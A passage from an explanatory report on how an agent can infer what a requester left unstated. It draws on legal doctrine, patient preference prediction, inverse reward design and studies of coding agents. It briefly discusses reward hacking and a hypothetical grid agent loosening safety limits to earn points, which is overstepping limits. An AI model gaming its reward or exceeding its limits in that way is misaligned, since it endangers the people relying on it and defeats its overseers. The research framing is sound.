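| Method | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- |
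| ExPerT, text and typing | 0.398 |
| ExPerT, text only | 0.488 |
| ExPerT, typing only | 0.790 |
| Always answering "novice" | 0.95 |
| In-Dialogue Learning, the strongest earlier method | 1.162 |
| Random guessing | 1.600 |

Park and colleagues emphasise that their error is 65.7% lower than that of In-Dialogue Learning, which draws on facts about the user from the conversation. That is a low bar, because always answering "novice" would have beaten every earlier method they tested. The "novice" row is calculated from their counts, in which 651 of the 1,270 questions had that label, and doesn't appear in their paper. The comparison with the text-only version is more informative about typing, which reduced the error by about 18%.

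The ten labelled examples probably also matter a good deal. Performance fell when the examples came from other people, so the system would be less accurate for a requester it had never dealt with.

The mean absolute error also barely reflects performance on experts, who asked only 45 of the 1,270 questions. A system that mistook every expert for a novice would add only 0.14 to it. The mean squared error was 0.698, higher than the mean absolute error. Because the scale uses whole levels, some estimates must have been off by two levels or more.

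In one example, a self-rated expert wrote, "Tell me everything that you know about priority scheduling and multilevel queue scheduling." The text-only version classed them as a novice because the request was so broad. The full system classed them correctly, partly because they had typed the technical terms without hesitation. In another example, a self-rated beginner in chemistry typed a question about spectroscopy fluently, and the typing-only version rated them proficient.

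People's ratings of their own expertise changed within a session, rising as they became familiar with a topic and falling when they met an unfamiliar concept. This supports judging a requester's knowledge separately for each circumstance. But because the study used these self-ratings as its labels, a system would be marked correct for agreeing with a novice who wrongly considered themselves an expert. The study therefore can't show how well such a system would detect misplaced confidence.

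### Underrating experts and overrating novices

An agent that treats an expert as average will tell her things she already knows, and may undo something she did on purpose. It may also take her words less seriously than it should. *A model of rational interlocutors* describes a study in which listeners followed instructions to click pictures of a witch, a man on a magic carpet and Santa, and then heard "click the ferry". In the local dialect, "ferry" sounds like "fairy". The display showed a ferry and a mermaid, but no fairy. Listeners wrongly clicked the mermaid more often when the instructions came from a non-native speaker who had made mistakes earlier, because they trusted the speaker less and relied more on their own idea of what the instruction was likely to be.

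The opposite mistake is to credit a confident novice with knowledge they don't have. Suppose 80% of experts and 8% of other requesters write in a confident, technical style, making it 10 times as common among experts. Among the 8,155 silent requesters, 292 experts and 623 others would write this way. An agent that assumed all 915 had allowed for the hold would be wrong about 648 of them, compared with 267 if it assumed that none had.

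Assuming that nobody in this group knows would therefore produce fewer mistakes, but 252 of the 267 would be about experts. The agent can reduce both kinds of mistake by looking for evidence about the hold itself, such as whether the requester is listed as a recipient of the lawyers' notice.

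## How law and medicine choose between the usual case and the individual

Judges and doctors often know both what is usual and something about the individual, and they need a rule for when to rely on what they know about the individual instead of what is usual. A well-known rule of this kind in contract law comes from *Hadley v. Baxendale* (1854), an English Court of Exchequer case about a broken mill shaft.

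### The broken shaft

The plaintiffs were millers in Gloucester whose mill stopped when its crankshaft broke. The engineers in Greenwich who had made the steam engine needed the old shaft as a pattern for a new one, so the millers paid a firm of carriers £2 4s to take it there. The carriers had promised next-day delivery, but through their neglect the shaft arrived late, and the mill stood idle for several extra days. A jury awarded the millers damages, and the carriers objected that the losses were too remote for them to be liable.

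Baron Alderson, who gave the judgment, ordered a new trial and set out which losses a party who breaks a contract must pay for:

- losses that arise naturally from the breach, "according to the usual course of things"
- losses that both parties can reasonably be supposed to have contemplated, when they made the contract, as a probable result of breaking it.

If the millers had told the carriers about special circumstances, the carriers would have had to pay for the losses that ordinarily follow in those circumstances. Carriers who knew of no special circumstances could have contemplated only the losses that follow in most cases.

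Alderson then worked out what these carriers could have contemplated. They knew, he said, that the article was a broken mill shaft and that the senders were the millers. But a miller might send off a broken shaft while a spare kept the mill running, or while other faulty machinery would have kept it idle anyway. In "the great multitude of cases" of millers sending broken shafts by carrier, a delay would not cost them profits. So the carriers could not reasonably have contemplated the lost profits, and the new jury should leave them out of the damages.

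This inference uses a base rate to estimate what someone had in mind, but that person received the request rather than made it. The millers knew that their mill had stopped. Alderson also had no figures on how many millers kept a spare shaft, and he thought the point obvious.

The greater difficulty is that Alderson's statement that nobody had communicated the special circumstances conflicts with the facts printed with the judgment. According to those facts, the millers' servant told the carriers' clerk that the mill had stopped and that the shaft must go immediately. Alderson did not explain the discrepancy. The servant's message changes which cases are comparable. Most millers who send a broken shaft may lose nothing by a delay, but most who say that the mill has stopped and the shaft is urgent probably do. The same reasoning, applied to that narrower group, would have favoured the millers.

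### When personal history outranks custom

American commercial law explicitly ranks the two kinds of evidence. Section 1-303 of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that US states enact individually, covers evidence that helps show what an agreement means. Suppose a café and a coffee roaster agree on "one sack of beans a week" and later disagree about how much a sack is.

| Evidence, from strongest to weakest | What it covers | In the café's case |
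| --- | --- | --- |
| Express terms | What the agreement states | It doesn't give a weight |
| Course of performance | How the parties have acted under this agreement | The café has accepted 30 kg sacks for two months |
| Course of dealing | How they acted in earlier transactions | The roaster used to deliver 50 kg sacks |
| Usage of trade | What is customary in the trade | Local roasters mean 60 kg |

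A court would first have to try to read these as consistent. If that were unreasonable, it would apply the ranking in the West Virginia Legislature's *Course of performance, course of dealing, and usage of trade* and settle on 30 kg. Lieber's servant follows a similar ranking when he buys the cuts that his own household uses for soup, whatever other households prefer.

The Hawaii State Legislature's *Comments to Official Text* justifies an older version of the rule on the grounds that "the parties themselves know best what they have meant" and that what they do under the agreement is the best sign of that meaning.

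Not every act counts. By the definition in the New York State Senate's *Course of Performance, Course of Dealing, and Usage of Trade* (2014), a course of performance requires an agreement with repeated occasions for one side to perform. The other side must also know what it is getting, have a chance to object, and accept it anyway. A café that had never noticed the sacks were light would not have accepted 30 kg in this sense. The law therefore asks for a good deal of individual evidence before it lets that evidence displace custom, but then lets it displace custom completely. (The calculation for expert requesters, by contrast, moves the estimate a little with each piece of evidence.)

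If the agreement had said "60 kg", that figure would normally prevail over two months of lighter sacks. Even then, the café's conduct could help show that it had waived the term.

A party who wants to prove a usage of trade must also give the other side enough notice to prevent unfair surprise. The section does not require such notice for the parties' own history, presumably because both took part in it.

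### What an agent knows about the principal

In the law of agency, an agent acts on the instructions of a principal. The main American summary of this law is the American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Agency*. Section 2.02, which OpenCasebook's *Agency* (2025) reproduces, covers how an agent may interpret an instruction.

If the agent knows what the principal means by the words, that meaning governs. The reasonable-person test, which lawyers tend to associate with this rule, applies only when the agent doesn't know. The words are then interpreted as a reasonable person in the agent's position would interpret them, considering the context and any circumstances the agent has notice of.

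A principal's habits can therefore show what her words mean, or only give the agent a reason for caution. Suppose a collector asks an agent to buy "first editions", and the agent knows from earlier purchases that she uses the phrase only for first printings. The agent has to follow her usage even if booksellers use the phrase more loosely. If the agent knows only that she has never spent more than $500 on a book, this doesn't settle what her words mean, but a reasonable agent would still hesitate to pay $5,000.

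The official comments start from the usual case. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018), a news page about a dispute over roof shingles, quotes their assumption that a principal who wants something done also wants the agent to take the incidental steps. For example, someone who sends an agent across the country with a package has authorised the agent to buy petrol.

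OpenCasebook has an example where this assumption fails. Paul hires Adam to sign contracts for some first-edition gaming books. Unknown to Paul, the seller is a man who bullied him at school, and the seller's contract includes a clause that sends any claim about the bullying to arbitration. Adam has no authority to sign a contract with that clause, because no reasonable person would think an instruction to buy books included permission to give up a trial over something unrelated. The example resembles a real case, *Yazedjian v. ARC Santa Catalina* (2018), where a tax and estate-planning lawyer had signed an arbitration agreement in a client's hospital admission forms. The court held that he lacked authority to do so.

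Elsewhere, the Restatement limits how far an agent may rely on guesses about what the principal already knows. An agent needs the principal's consent to do something that would otherwise breach the duty of loyalty, such as buying the principal's land for himself. Under section 8.06 in the American Law Institute's *Restatement of Agency (Third) Excerpts* (2006), he must first disclose every material fact that he knows would reasonably affect the principal's judgment. He may omit a fact only if the principal has shown that she already knows it or does not want to know it. He could not omit a planned railway station on the grounds that most landowners know about it. The rule requires evidence about the individual principal, probably because the agent gains if she is ignorant.

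### Three ways to fill a gap in a contract

When a contract doesn't cover what has happened, and neither its words nor the parties' history helps, a court applies a default rule, a term that holds unless the parties have agreed otherwise. Legal scholars disagree about what purpose default rules should serve.

One answer is to supply the term most parties would want. FindLaw's entry on default rules calls such rules "majoritarian" or "market-mimicking". The argument for them is that they save effort. If 80 of every 100 pairs of parties want term A, 20 want term B, and writing a term costs $50, then a default of A costs the parties $1,000 in total, because 20 pairs write their own term, while a default of B would cost them $4,000.

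The main objection is that counting parties ignores how much each of them stands to lose. Suppose nobody writes anything, perhaps because nobody knows the default. If each of the 20 pairs loses $1,000 under A and each of the 80 loses $100 under B, then A costs $20,000 in total, while B, the less popular term, costs $8,000.

Another answer is to work out what these particular parties would have agreed. *A Relational Theory of Default Rules for Commercial Contracts* (Scott, 1990) describes a wave of scholarship that favoured such "particularized" rules over the general ones that courts and legislatures were using. Particularized rules give unusual parties a term that suits them without their having to write it. But a court has to reconstruct a bargain that was never made, using evidence from two parties who now have reason to give conflicting accounts. That is slow and expensive, and the parties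 can't predict the result. Under a general rule, they at least know in advance what they need to change.

In *Filling Gaps in Incomplete Contracts* (1989), the legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner proposed that some defaults should be terms that the better-informed party does not want, which they called penalty defaults. To get a different term, that party has to ask for it, which reveals what they know.

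*Hadley v. Baxendale* is one of their examples. The miller knows what a stoppage costs, but the carrier doesn't. If carriers had to pay for every loss, a miller with a stopped mill would have no reason to mention it, and carriers couldn't tell which packages needed special care. Because carriers don't have to pay for unusual losses they haven't been told about, the miller has a reason to speak up, and the carrier can then charge more or send the shaft ahead of other goods. Alderson similarly said that if the carriers had known the circumstances, the two sides might have agreed on special terms, and that it would be unjust to deprive them of that chance.

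A penalty default works only on people who know about it. A miller who has never heard of the rule says nothing and bears the loss. Informed parties may also keep quiet because, as the legal scholar Barry Adler pointed out, a customer who reveals an unusual risk may lose a price that the seller set for the average customer. Ayres and Gertner accepted that this makes information harder to draw out, but denied that it was an argument for giving everyone the term most parties would want. They thought the right default depends on why the contract has a gap.

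That last point matters when people failed to picture a circumstance. If both sides left something out because writing it down wasn't worth the trouble, the term most parties would want is a sensible default. If one side kept quiet to gain an advantage, a penalty default may prompt it to disclose the information. But if neither side had thought of the circumstance, no penalty could have made them mention it, and a court would have to fall back on what most parties would want or what these two would have wanted.

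Penalty defaults also differ from the other two in that they aren't based on an estimate of what the silent party wanted. They can, however, make later silences more informative, because people who know that silence will put them at a disadvantage are more likely to mention anything unusual they are aware of.

### Patients who can no longer say

For a patient who has permanently lost the ability to decide, it is too late to encourage disclosure. People can record the treatment they would want in an advance directive, but most don't. Existing directives often don't cover the situation that arises, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* notes in reviewing the arguments about prediction.

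*A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) begins with the case of S, a married woman of 26 who collapsed at home and suffered a severe brain injury. Six months later she was in a persistent vegetative state and depended on artificial nutrition. She had left no directive, and her husband and parents strongly disagreed about what she would have wanted.

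In many countries, the person who decides for S should choose what she would choose if she could. Doctors and lawyers call this standard substituted judgment. It applies even if S never imagined being in her condition, and at 26 she may well not have.

### How well relatives predict

In 2006 Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler published a systematic review of how accurately surrogates, usually relatives, predict patients' choices. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* cites such a review as showing that surrogates are wrong in about a third of cases.

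Other papers describe the evidence more harshly. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* describes surrogates as "no more reliable than chance", while Earp and colleagues put them slightly above chance when it is unclear which treatment is medically best. Being right about two-thirds of the time is clearly better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, which would be right half the time, but the margin is not comfortable for decisions about life and death. The harsher descriptions may be fair for the hardest cases.

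Talking about the subject beforehand seems to help less than one would expect. *I Wish I Knew*, a study of older adults and their partners, cites earlier research in which such conversations did not significantly improve surrogates' accuracy and only made them less likely to answer that they didn't know. This is a reason for caution about any rule that ranks personal knowledge above general patterns, since a husband or wife may misread the evidence about their spouse despite having more of it than anyone else.

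### Predicting from people like the patient

In 2014, Rid and Wendler formally proposed a Patient Preference Predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would ask many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and what treatment they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would then find patterns in the answers and estimate what an incapacitated patient with similar characteristics would choose. Rid and Wendler expected it to do well for an "average" person.

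Suppose 80% of women like S would refuse tube feeding in her condition. A predictor with no other information would predict refusal for all of them. It would be right 80% of the time, more often than relatives are, but wrong about every woman in the other 20%. Some of those women's relatives would correctly say that she would accept tube feeding. Even two methods with the same average accuracy can treat unusual patients very differently.

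Critics object that such a predictor would treat a patient as a statistic even when its prediction was correct. *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* restates the objection as the claim that decisions about a patient's care should rest on factors that reflect her own values, not on correlations with race, age or social class. In the strongest version, which Earp and colleagues attribute to the philosopher Stephen John, a decision should use only the reasons, values and evidence that the patient would have used herself. S, for example, would presumably not have decided about tube feeding by looking up what other 26-year-old women prefer.

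One reply is that respecting S means choosing what she would have chosen, however one finds out. On that view, if a predictor is right more often than her family, using it respects her more often than relying on them does. The dispute depends on whether the way people reach a decision about S matters in itself. Someone who thinks it does can accept every claim about accuracy and still reject the predictor.

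Critics have also argued that a machine can't appreciate a patient's reasons. Earp and colleagues answer that nobody demands this of relatives. If a brother correctly reports what S told him last month, people accept his word even if he never understood why she felt that way, and many patients can't explain their own preferences either. This is a good answer, but it doesn't help a predictor that uses only population data, because the brother is repeating something S said and the data contains nothing from her.

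### A predictor for one person

Earp and colleagues therefore proposed a personalised version, a large language model fine-tuned (trained further) on material by or about the patient, such as emails, medical records, past treatment decisions and answers to questionnaires. The population model might predict that S would refuse tube feeding because most similar women would, while the personalised one might predict from her own writing that she would want it to continue. With enough material, the personalised prediction wouldn't depend on her resembling other people.

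That condition matters because a language model begins with patterns from a great deal of other people's text, so with only a few emails from S it would probably drift back towards what is typical. Earp and colleagues suggest using the population predictor when there is too little time or material for a personal one, and one of their designs combines the two by starting from a model trained on population data and then adding the patient's own.

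Personal data raise a separate objection. The philosopher Jakob Mainz argues that people have preferences about how others work out what they want. S might hate a machine going through her old social media posts, even if it reached the right answer. Earp and colleagues reply that using the predictor should be voluntary and that people should be able to rule out particular sources. This answers the objection for people who leave instructions about the predictor, but S left none. Earp and colleagues take no position on whether to use it without prior consent, beyond saying that early use should follow existing law and ethical standards.

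### The first test

*The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) says that nobody has yet completed and formally tested the full design for its personalised predictor. It describes one early test of a similar system, published by Starke and colleagues in *NEJM AI*. That prototype used somewhat different machine-learning methods and reached a mean accuracy of up to 70.6%, which its developers called on par with or better than typical estimates for human surrogates. Two of the developers, Starke and Jox, had earlier said it was overly optimistic to expect a personalised predictor to overcome its technical problems soon.

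The result is encouraging but modest, only a few points above surrogates' accuracy of about two-thirds, and "up to" means it is the best result rather than a typical one. An average also doesn't show how the prototype did on unusual patients, since a program can score well by giving everyone the majority's answer.

An unconscious patient can't confirm a prediction of what they want, so researchers give healthy people hypothetical scenarios and compare their answers with the predictions. Earp and colleagues suggest also studying people who are close to losing capacity, and asking them again if they recover. But a review cited in *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* found that about 30% of patients change their preferences unpredictably, so even a perfect model of what S wanted at 24 could be wrong about what she would want at 26.

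Ballantyne and Style, who commented on the original proposal, suggested using the predictor earlier, to draft an advance directive while the person can still correct it. S would then have read a prediction about tube feeding and approved or changed it. Her family would have had her own answer, even if she had never thought about the question before.

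## What an instruction implies for a circumstance its giver did not picture

An agent that thinks a requester never considered the hold still has to work out what the request implies for the held files. AI researchers have studied a version of this problem in which the instruction is a reward function, a rule that gives an AI system points for what it does. The system looks for the behaviour that earns the most points. The designer is the person who writes the rule, and the environment is the setting in which the system acts, including everything it may encounter there.

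*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass where it can. She expects only grass and dirt paths, so her reward function covers only those. The robot then comes to some lava. The function does not penalise lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight into the lava.

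Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose treating the written reward as evidence of what Alice wants, but only in the environment she designed it for. If that environment has no lava, a reward function that penalises lava and one that ignores it produce the same behaviour, so Alice's choice of one that ignores lava is no reason to think she would reject one that penalises it.

### The formula

The true reward is what the designer actually wants, and the written reward is what she gives the system. The model says how likely she is to write a particular reward:

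P(written reward | true reward, pictured environment) ∝ exp(β × expected true reward of the behaviour it produces there)

"There" means in the environment she pictured. β measures how reliably she chooses a reward that works well in that environment. If β is 0, she chooses at random, so the written reward gives no information. If β is large, she nearly always chooses one of the best rewards. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare her to the speaker in the rational speech act model, who chooses words in much the same way.

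Bayes' rule then gives the agent what it needs:

P(true reward | written reward, pictured environment) ∝ P(written reward | true reward, pictured environment) × P(true reward)

The last term is the prior, which is how plausible each true reward was before Alice wrote anything.

Suppose, using invented figures, that lava is equally likely to be harmless or a disaster that subtracts 10 points, and that β is 1. Alice can write a reward that ignores lava or one that penalises it.

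If she pictured no lava, both rewards send the robot along the same route for 5 points, so she is equally likely to write either. If she pictured lava on the shortest route, the reward with no lava penalty sends the robot across it. Crossing earns 5 points if lava is harmless and −5 if it is a disaster. The reward that penalises lava sends the robot on a detour that earns 4 points.

| | Alice pictured no lava | Alice pictured lava |
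| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance she ignores lava, if it is harmless | 50% | 73% |
| Chance she ignores lava, if it is a disaster | 50% | 0.01% |
| Chance lava is a disaster, given that she ignored it | 50% | 0.02% |

The same written reward can almost rule out a disaster or provide no evidence about it, depending entirely on what Alice pictured.

### Lavaland

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in Lavaland, a simulated grid of terrain squares. The map for which the designer wrote the reward was 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. There were four conditions:

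| Condition | What the robot could detect | How the written reward could mislead it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Side effects | Each type of terrain, including lava | Its value for lava was arbitrary |
| Reward hacking | Readings from two sensors that had always agreed | Lava looked like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 measurements, with no indicator for lava | The designer had fitted it to 1,000 samples of familiar terrain |
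| Classifier | The output of a program that knew only dirt, grass and target | The program could label lava as the target |

In the last two conditions, the written reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. The researchers counted how often the robot entered lava and compared the count with that of a robot that took the written reward literally.

The robot using inverse reward design avoided lava better in the first two conditions, and the results with raw observations were similar. Both robots did much worse in the classifier condition. The literal robot did worse because the program had a fair chance of mistaking at least one lava square for the target. The robot using inverse reward design had to reason from behaviour planned on terrain that the program had already labelled. This made it harder to find a reward that matched the behaviour and to work out how uncertain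 to be about it.

Part of the success came from cautious planning. The robot sampled the true rewards that were still plausible and chose the route that did best under the worst of them. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that such a robot also avoids good surprises, such as a giant pot of gold. The designer was simulated, so the experiments don't show how well the model describes the mistakes real people make.

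### Taking the pictured environment as given

Inverse reward design assumes that the agent already knows which environment the designer pictured. This is reasonable in Lavaland, where the researchers supply the map, but much less so when someone types "clear the old logs", because the request doesn't specify which circumstances they had in mind.

The comparison between rewards and requests is otherwise fairly accurate. *Cheap Reward Hacking Detection* (2026) explicitly treats the user's prompt as the written reward and the user's intent as the true reward. The gap between the two includes constraints that the user assumed but never stated.

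Some later methods get designers to consider more environments. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), a designer writes a separate reward for each of several environments, and the method combines the rewards. *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) has the agent propose new environments to the designer and treats each written reward as reliable only for the environments considered up to that point. In both, the agent still knows which environments the designer has considered.

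A designer's picture can be wrong as well as incomplete. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) describes a supervisor who has confused two switches, one leading to a safe state and one to an unsafe state. Any reward that makes the agent press the correct switch will look wrong to the supervisor, so no single reward function fits both the supervisor's beliefs and the real switches. The paper concludes that the agent should instead work out which states the person expects it to reach or avoid, and act to meet those expectations. A requester who wrongly thinks the hold ended last month is in the same position as the supervisor.

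Mechergui and Sreedharan tested this on five kinds of simulated grid task. A simplified version of inverse reward design violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations on average, depending on the task and the size of the grid. Their method violated none, but it asked between 1.4 and 14 questions on average. The comparison is somewhat unfair to inverse reward design, because the simplified version left out the probability calculation and couldn't ask questions, while their method was given the person's full mistaken picture.

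*Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) comes closer to dropping that assumption. In its example, a tourist who doesn't know the city has a metro asks for a route to an art museum. The tourist expects to cross the river and walk through the centre, but mentions neither because both seem unavoidable. The agent's metro route may skip them. The agent starts with a set of ways the tourist might picture the city. For each one, it collects the places the tourist would consider unavoidable. It asks about these places only when it can't find a route that includes them all.

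In three of the four simulated environments, on 8×8 grids, this took about 3.2 questions, compared with 11.6 for asking about everything. But when the method plans its questions, it treats "yes" and "no" as equally likely and doesn't use any information about what tourists usually picture.

### Averaging over what the requester may have pictured

A typical-use prior could supply that information. Let M stand for an environment that the requester may have pictured, and P(M) for its typical-use prior. Then:

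P(true reward | written reward) ∝ P(true reward) × Σ P(M) × P(written reward | true reward, M)

The Σ means that the agent adds up the results for every possible M. The formula is new to this report, though parts of it have precedents. *Building Second-Order Mental Models for Human-Robot Interaction* (2019) infers a person's goal by adding up the results for each belief the person might have about a robot. *Understanding Epistemic Language with a Language-augmented Bayesian Theory of Mind* (2024) infers goals and beliefs together. Both methods use a person's actions as evidence rather than written instructions.

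Suppose the agent thinks there is a 20% chance that Alice pictured lava. If lava is harmless, the chance that she would ignore it is 0.2 × 0.73 + 0.8 × 0.5, or about 55%. If lava is a disaster, that chance is about 40%. So if she ignored lava, the chance that it is a disaster is 0.40/0.95, or about 42%. If the agent instead thinks there is an 80% chance that she pictured lava, the result falls to about 13%.

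The formula assumes that what Alice pictured doesn't depend on what she wants. That may be false, since people who would suffer most from a circumstance have more reason to think about it. An agent could allow for this by using a different P(M) for each true reward.

A wrong prior can make the agent too timid or too bold. If 80% of designers picture lava but the agent assumes 20%, it will treat too many deliberate omissions as oversights, so it will detour around harmless lava or keep asking about something the designer has already dismissed. If only 20% picture lava but the agent assumes 80%, it may cross lava the designer never considered.

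The agent does worst when it is sure that Alice pictured lava and she didn't. Her silence about lava then leads it to lower its estimate of the chance of a disaster from 50% to 0.02%, and it would have done better to ignore that silence. Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021), in *Human irrationality*, found something similar when a robot infers what people want from their behaviour. If the robot mistakes systematic errors for random ones, it can do worse than if it had kept its prior.

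The typical-use prior makes little difference to a robot that plans for the worst case, as the one in Lavaland did. That robot would probably avoid the lava whether the chance of disaster was 42% or 13%, because disaster is plausible at both. An agent benefits from the prior only if it also considers how likely each outcome is.

### Not pictured and not authorised

Even if the agent is right that the requester didn't picture something, she may still have authorised it, in the sense that her request permits the agent to go ahead. The log-file example includes all four combinations:

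| | Authorised | Not authorised |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pictured | Held logs, when the requester knows the lawyers have copies and wants the originals gone | Held logs, when the requester thinks nobody needs to be told to leave them |
| Not pictured | Compressed logs from a retired program she has never heard of | Held logs, when she has never heard of the hold |

The agent can decide what to do with the compressed logs from the purpose of the instruction. Under nearly every plausible true reward in the formula, these logs have the same value as the others, so the agent can delete them without asking, whether or not she pictured them.

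The plausible true rewards differ on lava and on held logs, so what the person pictured matters in those cases. An agent should therefore check whether the instruction's purpose already determines what to do before estimating what the requester pictured. An agent that stopped at every file the requester had not pictured would make the same mistake as the robot that avoids the pot of gold.

### Asking or acting

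Sometimes reasoning about the instruction can't settle what the requester wants. *Active Inverse Reward Design* (Mindermann, Shah and colleagues, 2018) describes a flight-booking agent whose designer penalises high prices and stopovers but forgets overnight flights. With her reward, the agent correctly picks a $7 daytime nonstop flight from the options she is looking at. The next time, it picks a cheaper overnight flight, although she would pay $3 extra to avoid one. Her written reward shows only that she preferred the $7 flight, so inverse reward design can't recover her dislike of overnight flights.

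The agent asks the designer to choose between two reward functions, one that would lead it to pick a $6 overnight flight and one that would lead it to pick an $8 daytime flight. Her choice gives the agent information about her preferences that the original reward could not. In similar simulations, asking small questions like this outperformed ordinary inverse reward design after as few as five answers. Real people would probably be harder to learn from, because the simulated designer answered according to the same model that the agent used to interpret the answers.

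Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a more general reason to keep asking. They argue that a sufficiently capable system pursuing a fixed goal about outcomes tends to cause a catastrophe, because a safe goal would have to contain an impractical amount of information. For example, an agent that runs a power grid's software and earns points for fewer outages might loosen the safety limits that trigger shutdowns. Designers can correct any one failure once they know about it, but there are too many to list in advance. The main proof relies on the strong assumption that knowing how good one outcome is reveals nothing about any other. But a person who asks for a clean-up can't list every exception either, and the agent can handle an exception by asking when it comes up.

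Asking has a cost too, so the agent needs to compare it with the expected loss from acting. Suppose, with invented costs, that a wrong deletion costs 100 and a question costs 2. Suppose also that 90% of requesters who hadn't pictured the hold would object to losing the held files. For now, assume that a requester who pictured the hold and said nothing wants the deletion. The expected loss from deleting is then:

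chance the requester had not pictured the hold × 90% × cost of a wrong deletion

Based on the earlier figures, requesters who didn't mention the hold had it in mind 2.4% of the time if they were average and 86% of the time if they were experts.

| Requester | Had not pictured the hold | Expected loss if a wrong deletion costs 100 | Expected loss if it can be undone for 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
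| Average | 97.6% | 88 | 4.4 |
| Expert | 14% | 12 | 0.6 |

If the deletion is permanent, the agent should ask both requesters, because 88 and 12 are both far more than 2. If it can be undone for 5, the agent should ask only the average requester.

For a permanent deletion, asking is worthwhile whenever the chance that the requester would object is above 2%, so the agent would have to be about 98% sure that the requester had pictured the hold before skipping the question. If the deletion can be undone, asking is worthwhile only when the chance of an objection is above 40%.

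Under these thresholds, a wrong estimate matters only if it changes whether the agent asks. With a permanent deletion, the agent asks both the expert and the average requester, so confusing them changes nothing. With a reversible one, treating an expert as average adds about 1.4 to the expected loss because the agent asks an unnecessary question, and treating an average requester as an expert adds about 2.4. If the agent can make the deletion reversible, for example by moving the held files to another disk, it also reduces the harm from bad estimates.

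The assumption about silent requesters matters most for the expert, who may have said nothing because she thinks every competent agent leaves held files alone. If half the experts who pictured the hold want the files kept, the expected loss from deleting rises from 12 to about 55 when the deletion is permanent, and from 0.6 to about 2.8 when it can be undone. The agent should then ask her in both cases. For the reversible deletion, asking becomes the better choice once about a third of these experts want the files kept. The assumption hardly matters for average requesters, because so few of them pictured the hold.

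The calculation also assumes that a question gets a useful answer. If the agent asks "Shall I delete the old logs?", a requester who has never heard of the hold would say yes, and the agent would learn nothing. Asking "Some of these logs are under a legal hold. Should I delete those too?" would give her the information she was missing. Tulli and colleagues similarly rely on people being able to recognise what they want when asked about it, even if they couldn't have listed it beforehand. The agent also has to use the answer well. *Interactive Task Alignment as a POMDP* (2026) proposes measuring whether conversation improves an agent's estimate of the intended task separately from how well the agent carries out the task.

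If the hold is still in force, though, the requester may have no authority to approve the deletion, even if she clearly had it in mind, so the agent should ask the lawyers instead. It can delete the other old logs while it waits.

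## How well current AI agents detect what a requester did not picture

An agent can compare the downsides of asking and acting only if it detects that the requester may have missed something. Researchers have studied how well agents detect this, using logs of real coding sessions and artificial tasks built around a user's mistake, and so far agents mostly do badly.

### Real coding sessions

The evidence from real use comes from the 100 SWE-chat sessions that Ruan and colleagues asked software engineers to read. In the 47 sessions where the user's first instruction was incomplete or incorrect, the agents responded in three ways:

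| What the agent did | Sessions | Share |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Followed the instruction literally | 22 | 46.8% |
| Asked a question, but within the user's mistaken view of the problem | 16 | 34.0% |
| Recognised the gap and acted on it | 9 | 19.1% |

Following the instruction literally would have left the job unfinished in all 47 cases. The agents in the second row resemble one that asks "Shall I delete the old logs?" without mentioning the hold, so asking questions often doesn't show that agents notice what users miss.

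Nine of 47 sessions is a small sample, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 10% to about a third. Ruan and colleagues also chose only sessions with more than eight turns, which makes agents look worse than they are if users tend to finish sooner when the agent gets things right.

Only some of the 47 users overlooked a circumstance. The engineers traced 25 of the gaps to the user's limited view of the project, 17 to the user's preferences, experience or expertise, and 5 to neither.

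### Prompting a model to consider the user's belief

BASIS has 390 artificial cases of users with a mistaken belief: 120 about preferences, 100 about software, 100 about education and 70 about culture. In one culture case, a home cook tries to dissolve sesame paste in boiling water as if it were a stock concentrate. One model suggested adding egg yolk or cornstarch to make it mix. GPT-5 corrected the assumption and suggested a better way to prepare the paste.

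Ruan and colleagues tested each model in two conditions. In the separate condition, the model received three independent requests: to infer the user's belief, to infer the user's background, and to help. The request for help didn't mention beliefs or include the model's other answers. In the inference-guided condition, the model received a single prompt to infer the user's belief and background and use them in its solution. Another model then scored the solutions against checklists, with a maximum score of 100.

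| Model | Separate | Inference-guided | Gain |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 24.41 | 37.45 | 13.04 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 19.60 | 31.21 | 11.61 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 32.55 | 37.94 | 5.39 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 42.32 | 47.55 | 5.23 |

The gain doesn't seem to come from extra reasoning alone. When told only to think step by step, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25.97, barely more than in the separate condition. The model can evidently work out more about a user's beliefs than it uses when someone simply asks it for help.

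In another test, Ruan and colleagues gave models the user's true belief and background, and the solutions generally improved. When they substituted a different user's belief and background, every model they tested scored lower on average than it did with no such information.

Qwen3.8-27B judged all the solutions, including its own, which is a weakness of these scores. It agreed with human experts 83% of the time on a sample of solutions, so the large gains are probably real, but small differences between models may not be.

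### Familiar subjects and individual users

Ruan and colleagues report that most models did better in software and culture than in preferences and education. They suggest that models know more about how software and cultural practices usually work, which makes a user's mistake easier to spot, while preferences and learning needs differ more from person to person. They did not test this explanation.

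If they are right, the pattern is what one would expect of agents that rely on typical use, because the usual case is a good guide only where people are alike. But GPT-5.6 Sol's results show that the pattern depends on what one measures:

| Domain | Inferring the belief, no history | Solution, no history | Solution, ten turns of history |
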